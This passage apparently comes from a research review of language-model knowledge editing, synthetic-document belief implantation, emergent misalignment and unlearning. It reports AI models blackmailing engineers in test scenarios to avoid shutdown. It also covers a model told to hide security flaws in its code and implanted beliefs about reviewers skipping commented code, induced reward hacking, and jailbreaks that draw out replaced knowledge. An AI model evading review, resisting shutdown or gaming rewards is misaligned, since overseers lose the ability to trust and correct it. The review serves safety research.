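| LoRA | 93.8 | 96.7 | 92.4 | 51.8 |
| GRACE | 91.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 99.5 |

GRACE scores almost perfectly on unrelated questions mostly because it rarely takes effect. The paper mentions 100 questions per test, but a score of 0.2% is impossible with that number, so the sample must have been larger. Text-only models gave similar results. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-J scored 30.1% on zsRE paraphrases after editing with GRACE, compared with 29.9% with no edit.

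Systems that retrieve facts as text can match a question by its meaning, so they handle reworded questions much better. LightEdit, by Jung and colleagues, retrieves the five most similar facts, uses a small classifier to discard those that are irrelevant to the question, and gives the rest to the model. It also makes the first token of the old answer less likely. After 1,000 edits to Llama 3.1 8B, the model gave the new answer to 94.8% of zsRE paraphrases and 81.4% of those in CounterFact. Its MMLU score stayed at 68%, while 1,000 edits with AlphaEdit reduced it to 37%.

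The classifier is essential, because without it the share of answers to unrelated zsRE questions that stayed the same fell from 99.7% to 46.1%. An irrelevant fact in the prompt can cause the same error as an overfitted edit. EVOKE's test, which put the edited fact in front of another question, also suggests this.

Retrieval can also fail to find the right fact. CRANE, Huang and colleagues' system, stores facts about images and trains the model to reason from them. On a collection of news and Wikipedia images unlike its training data, it answered 87.0% of questions correctly when the researchers supplied the right fact, but 69.8% when it had to retrieve the fact itself.

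The model may also read the right fact and reject it. In one example, the edit identified a building as Brasenose College, Oxford, but the image showed the central library of Mexico's national university. The model recognised the library in its written reasoning and rejected the edit. With the new fact placed directly in its prompt, Qwen2.5-VL relied on it for only 21.8% of the original questions, even though the images in this test did not openly contradict the edits.

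CRANE's training largely overcame this resistance, with a success rate of 96.9% on images that contradicted the edit. But the same training would presumably make the model more likely to accept a false entry in its database. CRANE also left only 68.1% of unrelated image questions unaffected, partly because the search returned an irrelevant fact for 18.5% of them. Discarding weak matches reduced that rate to 12.3% and raised the share of unaffected questions to 75.4%.

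Running these systems also takes resources that a weight edit does not need. Jung and colleagues note that LightEdit's classifier needs labelled training data and that more edits can mean more text to process for each question.

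## Edits meant to change a model's beliefs or behaviour

Safety researchers want to use weight edits to correct harmful behaviour, remove dangerous knowledge, and give test models specific false beliefs. Overfitting in any of these edits can give researchers false confidence, because the model passes the check used to make the edit but then fails in use.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional test scenarios to avoid being shut down. An edit meant to correct this behaviour, but trained on only one such scenario, might stop blackmail only in stories about shutdown, or make the model refuse to discuss blackmail at all. An edit meant to remove knowledge of a poison might make the model fail the test questions but still explain the poison in another context. A model with an implanted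 belief might repeat it when asked but ignore it when carrying out a task.

*Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) describes several possible uses for implanted beliefs. Researchers could use them to build model organisms, which are test models with deliberate flaws, to study how dangerous behaviour arises and how to detect it. A false belief could also serve as a honeypot, leading a misaligned model to do something that reveals its misalignment. False information about a hazardous topic could also replace what the model knows about it.

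### How synthetic document finetuning works

Synthetic document finetuning, or SDF, trains a model on many generated documents that treat a chosen claim as true. Wang and colleagues, who worked mainly at the AI company Anthropic, begin with a "universe context", a detailed description of a world in which the claim holds. One of their claims is that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. They draw a list of key facts from the description, and for each one a language model:

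1. lists types of document that might mention the fact, such as news articles or textbooks
2. turns each type into ideas for specific documents
3. writes several documents for each idea
4. criticises and revises them.

The researchers then train the target model on about 40,000 of these documents as if they were ordinary pretraining text.

The universe context helps settle which other beliefs should change along with the edited one, a problem that Hase and colleagues raised. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a world where gravity follows an inverse cube law. The length of a year might change in that world, or some mechanism might preserve it, and the universe context can specify which.

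This takes far more material than an ordinary edit. The documents average about 500 tokens, so one claim needs around 20 million tokens of text, which cost Slocum and colleagues about $80 to generate with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Models usually began to adopt a claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents.

### Tests of belief depth

Wang and colleagues count a model as believing a claim if it behaves consistently with the claim in many different contexts. Slocum and colleagues measure what they call belief depth by testing whether the model uses the claim in related tasks, maintains it when challenged, and represents it internally the way it represents true statements. They implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. The table shows how their behavioural tests apply to the cake claim.

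| Test | Task |
|---|---|
| Practical use | Write the code for a smart oven |
| Consequences | Describe the temperature safety rules of a commercial bakery |
| Rough estimates | Estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment |
| Self-scrutiny | Answer after a warning that recent training included something false |
| Criticism | Find the errors in a text that assumes 450°F |
| Debate | Answer over four turns while another model argues against the claim |

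A judge model decided whether each reply better fitted the false claim or the true one. It skipped ambiguous replies, so a model that often hedged could still score well on the rest.

The researchers compared SDF with prompting and AlphaEdit. For prompting, they had another model write 20 persuasive sets of instructions for each claim and used the most effective one. For AlphaEdit, they split the universe context into single-sentence facts and edited each one into the model.

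AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. It often installed one aspect of a claim without making the model apply the claim consistently. Prompted models used the claims in practical tasks and estimates but often abandoned them when challenged. SDF models did well on both kinds of test for most claims. The warning about false training data changed few of their answers, and in debates they often argued back, citing details from the invented world.

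Longer reasoning made little difference either. Slocum and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 reason for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering, and it changed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases. In one reply it noted that 350°F was common advice but still answered 450°F.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tested training a model to adopt whatever facts appear in a tagged part of its prompt. This worked better than prompting the original model. But when challenged, the trained model gave up its beliefs more easily than 25 models that had each been trained on 10,000 documents about a single claim.

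### Why document training did better than AlphaEdit

The comparison between SDF and AlphaEdit used claims that were detailed stories, whereas AlphaEdit is designed for simple links between a subject and an object. One claim to be installed was that a 2022 abortion amendment in Kansas had passed by 52% to 48%. "The amendment passed by 52%–48%" is short enough for AlphaEdit but doesn't identify the amendment. Adding the details makes the subject longer, and because AlphaEdit takes its key from the end of the subject, the new value becomes tied to that whole phrase. The results therefore don't show how AlphaEdit would compare with SDF on a simple fact such as who founded Microsoft.

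SDF also used much more text than AlphaEdit, so Slocum and colleagues tested whether more data would help AlphaEdit by giving it many rewordings of each fact. Its scores did not consistently improve. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that adding paraphrases made MEMIT's overfitting worse, although adding facts about the subject reduced it.

Variety seems to matter more than quantity in SDF too. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied how many different instructions they used to generate them. At one extreme, all the documents were paraphrases of the universe context. Models trained on these answered direct questions about as well as models trained on varied documents, but did much worse when they had to apply the claim to something else.

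The size of the weight change mattered less. A rank-one LoRA update worked poorly after one pass through the documents but well after ten. ROME's updates also have rank one, so low rank alone can't explain why ordinary edits are brittle. However, LoRA usually changes many matrices, while ROME changes only one.

### Claims that did not take hold

Slocum and colleagues sorted their claims into four groups by how much they conflicted with what the model already knew:

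- events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025
- earlier events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV tour in 2022
- subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air
- egregious errors, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

Beliefs in the egregious claims were the least stable. A model trained on the gravity claim used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Wang and colleagues saw the same thing in Claude 3.5 Haiku when they showed it the true and false accounts side by side. Scores on that test fell steadily as the claims became less plausible. Like the edited facts that reverted when a prompt hinted at the old answer, these beliefs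 were weakest when the question drew attention to the conflict with the true account.

Slocum and colleagues found that the unedited model's probabilities predicted fairly well which false claims training could instil. The probability of the false answer relative to the true one explained nearly 60% of the variation between claims on most tests. More varied training text helped with implausible claims. One such claim was that human reviewers always skip code that follows a comment telling them to ignore it. After training on 40,000 different documents, the model gave answers consistent with this claim 80% of the time, compared with 50% after the same amount of training on 2,000 repeated documents.

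The researchers examined internal representations with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's hidden states. They trained one kind on ordinary true and false statements and applied it to the implanted claims. Whether the claims were implanted by SDF or by prompting, these probes classified most of them as true and the original facts as false. This cannot be a strict test of belief, because the prompted models gave up the same claims under pressure.

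In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained probes to separate true claims from false ones and tested each probe on a claim left out of its training. The probes identified most of the false claims, but missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Even when a probe identified a claim as false, this does not prove that the model disbelieved it, because the probe may have responded to the style of the generated documents, which used words such as "surprising" more often than ordinary web text did.

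These results may somewhat overstate how well SDF works, because the researchers refined the method on the same Llama model they used for most of their tests. On two tests, the Gemma and Qwen3 models scored about 20% lower. But across models of 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models adopted the claims at least as strongly as smaller ones.

*What happens when you train models on false facts* reports a trade-off between overfitting and brittleness here too. A 3-billion-parameter model extended the implanted beliefs to related ones but also changed beliefs that should have stayed the same. An 8-billion-parameter model kept those beliefs unchanged but did not always update the related ones.

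### Traces left by narrow fine-tuning

SDF can also make a model bring up the implanted subject where it doesn't belong. Slocum and colleagues trained one model to believe that the drug Relyvrio had shown strong trial results and won unanimous approval. The model could then mention Relyvrio when asked about choosing a career in healthcare policy. They reduced this by mixing the synthetic documents with an equal number of web pages and putting a tag at the start of each synthetic document, so that the model learned to raise the subject mainly after the tag. The model still mentioned the subject somewhat more often than before training.

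Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found signs of the same problem inside the model. They ran the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 random web texts and compared their hidden states in a middle layer, at each of the first five tokens:

δⱼ = average over texts of [h_finetuned(j) − h_original(j)]

Here h(j) is the state at token j. The texts had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, so δ might contain little information about it. The researchers used two techniques to test this. One converts δ into a list of the tokens it most resembles. The other, steering, adds a multiple of δ to the model's hidden states while it writes.

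Both techniques revealed what the models had been fine-tuned on. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning data. Training on sequences of numbers had given one model a preference for cats. When the researchers steered this model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about cats.

The researchers then gave the hidden-state results to an AI agent, which had to work out what each of 33 models had been trained on. With five questions to each model, the agent identified the general subject or purpose in 91% of cases. Without those results, it succeeded in only 39%, even with 50 questions.

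Minder and colleagues interpret the traces as overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a constant push towards baking lowers the loss on all of them. To test this, they removed the push by replacing the part of each hidden state that lay along δ with the original model's value. This raised the loss on the fine-tuning documents. For a Qwen and a Llama model, it also lowered the loss on ordinary web text, so the push had made those models worse at predicting such text. The result for Gemma was unclear because replacing other parts of its hidden states had about the same effect on web text.

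This is an even cruder pattern than the any-mention rule, since it influences the model before anyone has mentioned the subject.

Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the traces. Adding one web text for every ten synthetic documents weakened them substantially. With equal amounts, the agent could no longer reliably identify the general subject. Mixing also weakened the belief, especially in the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Slocum and colleagues saw no large weakening in their 70-billion-parameter model, so larger models may learn the claim more easily from mixed data, though the two studies did not use identical training or tests.

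Ordinary chat training, which uses varied data, left little or no trace, so the traces matter most for research on test models. If one team implants a hidden flaw for another team to find, an obvious trace from the fine-tuning makes that flaw easier to find than one that arose naturally. Slocum and colleagues found that asking a model whether it had any surprising beliefs often exposed the implanted one.

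### Emergent misalignment

Narrow training can also change a model's behaviour far outside the subject of the training data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code could become misaligned in its answers to open-ended questions about power, harm and society, which they called emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reviews later work that produced the effect by training Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports. A single rank-one LoRA adapter was enough to produce it. The affected models may still refuse openly harmful requests, so a test of refusals alone could miss the change.

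An edit can spread far beyond its training examples, or work only on its exact question, because the training data fit more than one rule. For example, a set of bad answers to medical questions fits both "give bad advice about medicine" and "give bad advice about everything", since it contains no questions on other subjects that could count against the broader rule. The model's inductive bias determines which rule it learns.

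A model can learn both a narrow lesson and a broad one from the same training. Minder and colleagues studied a model that was trained on risky financial advice and was also misaligned more generally. When they steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks.

Ordinary fine-tuning seems to favour the broad lesson in these cases. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several learning schedules but found no strong example of a model that fitted the narrow data equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere. Other work covered in the 2026 review found ways to avoid broad misalignment by adding a KL penalty to fine-tuning. The narrower solution therefore appears to exist, but training may need an extra term to reach it.

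Misalignment spread unevenly, and Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues could use the original model's hidden states on a question to partly predict how misaligned the answer would become after fine-tuning. Similarly, Sun and colleagues found that a keyword's probability before training predicted how far the keyword would spread.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence, in *Model Spec Midtraining*, that fine-tuning data can fail to determine what a model learns from it. They first trained models on documents discussing a specification of the model's intended behaviour, then gave them alignment training. Models with identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on the specification discussed in the documents. The documents in effect supplied the inductive bias that the alignment data lacked.

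### Edits to behaviour

Training a model on documents about a behaviour can change how often the model does it. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on texts that discussed whether Claude tends to reward hack, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. The texts contained no examples of reward hacking, but the models did it more or less often depending on how the texts described Claude. The researchers describe the work as preliminary.

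The effects of such training can be hard to predict. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, researchers trained models on liberal or conservative conversations. The political shift weakened as questions moved further from the training topics, but it still affected results on a test of gender bias.

A belief may influence behaviour even if it fails the stricter tests. Wang and colleagues built a honeypot around the claim that reviewers ignore certain code comments. They instructed a model to hide security flaws in the code it wrote. After SDF, the model sometimes added such comments, which could help someone find the flaws. Yet when it compared the claim with the truth, it nearly always recognised the claim as false. Stating the claim in the prompt also worked, so SDF was unnecessary here.

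These experiments used collections of documents or conversations for training, so they provide little evidence about behavioural edits made from one or a few examples. A small edit to refusals, toxicity or honesty may generalise no better than a factual one. Someone who edits a model to refuse a particular request should at least test it on rewordings of that request, harmless questions on the same topic and harmful requests on other topics.

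### Whether removed knowledge stays removed

Wang and colleagues also used SDF to replace dangerous knowledge with false information, training Claude 3.5 Haiku on incorrect accounts of four hazardous topics. When they used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals, the model almost always gave the false information. The training may have slightly weakened its refusals. A second attack failed on the original model but worked on the edited one, and the score on a safety test fell from 0.96 to 0.90. The researchers did not establish whether the true information was still in the weights, and they suggest testing this with further fine-tuning.

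Most work on removing knowledge, or unlearning, tries to suppress it without supplying a substitute. Results from 2026 are discouraging because the removed knowledge can return, though the studies measure this recovery too differently to give one overall rate. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) tested edited versions of four models, and 16 of these regained more than 5 percentage points of accuracy on the removed knowledge. The worst regained about 28 points after scoring close to chance. Knowledge tended to return most with the methods that had looked best before the recovery test, so a low score immediately after an edit can be misleading.

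*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) also found that a substantial amount of removed knowledge was recoverable. For five methods, recovery was higher on multi-hop questions than on simple ones in most of the models tested. Factual edits often fail to carry over to multi-hop questions, and these removals seem to have the same weakness.

*SoK* (2026), a review with its own experiments, found that recovery tests distinguished every method except fine-tuning from the ideal result, a model retrained without the unwanted data. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found that erased concepts in small artificial networks could return after training on unrelated data, and that this training largely reversed the weight changes that had erased them.

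Developers can partly predict which models are vulnerable to regaining removed knowledge. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) describes a measure taken before any attempt at recovery. After the researchers controlled for other test scores, it still had a correlation of 0.33 with how much knowledge a model later regained. But its predictions of which individual facts would return were close to random, so it would be little help to a developer worried about one piece of dangerous knowledge.

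A model that recovers removed knowledge may have worked it out again rather than retained it. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) removed knowledge of 20 well-known algorithms from three models. Between 90% and 96% of the models' answers to test questions no longer revealed the algorithm. Yet without any hints, at least one model produced a working version of 11 of the 20. All 11 were among the easier ones, so the models may have worked them out again. If so, even completely erasing a piece of knowledge may not keep it from a model that can derive it from what remains.
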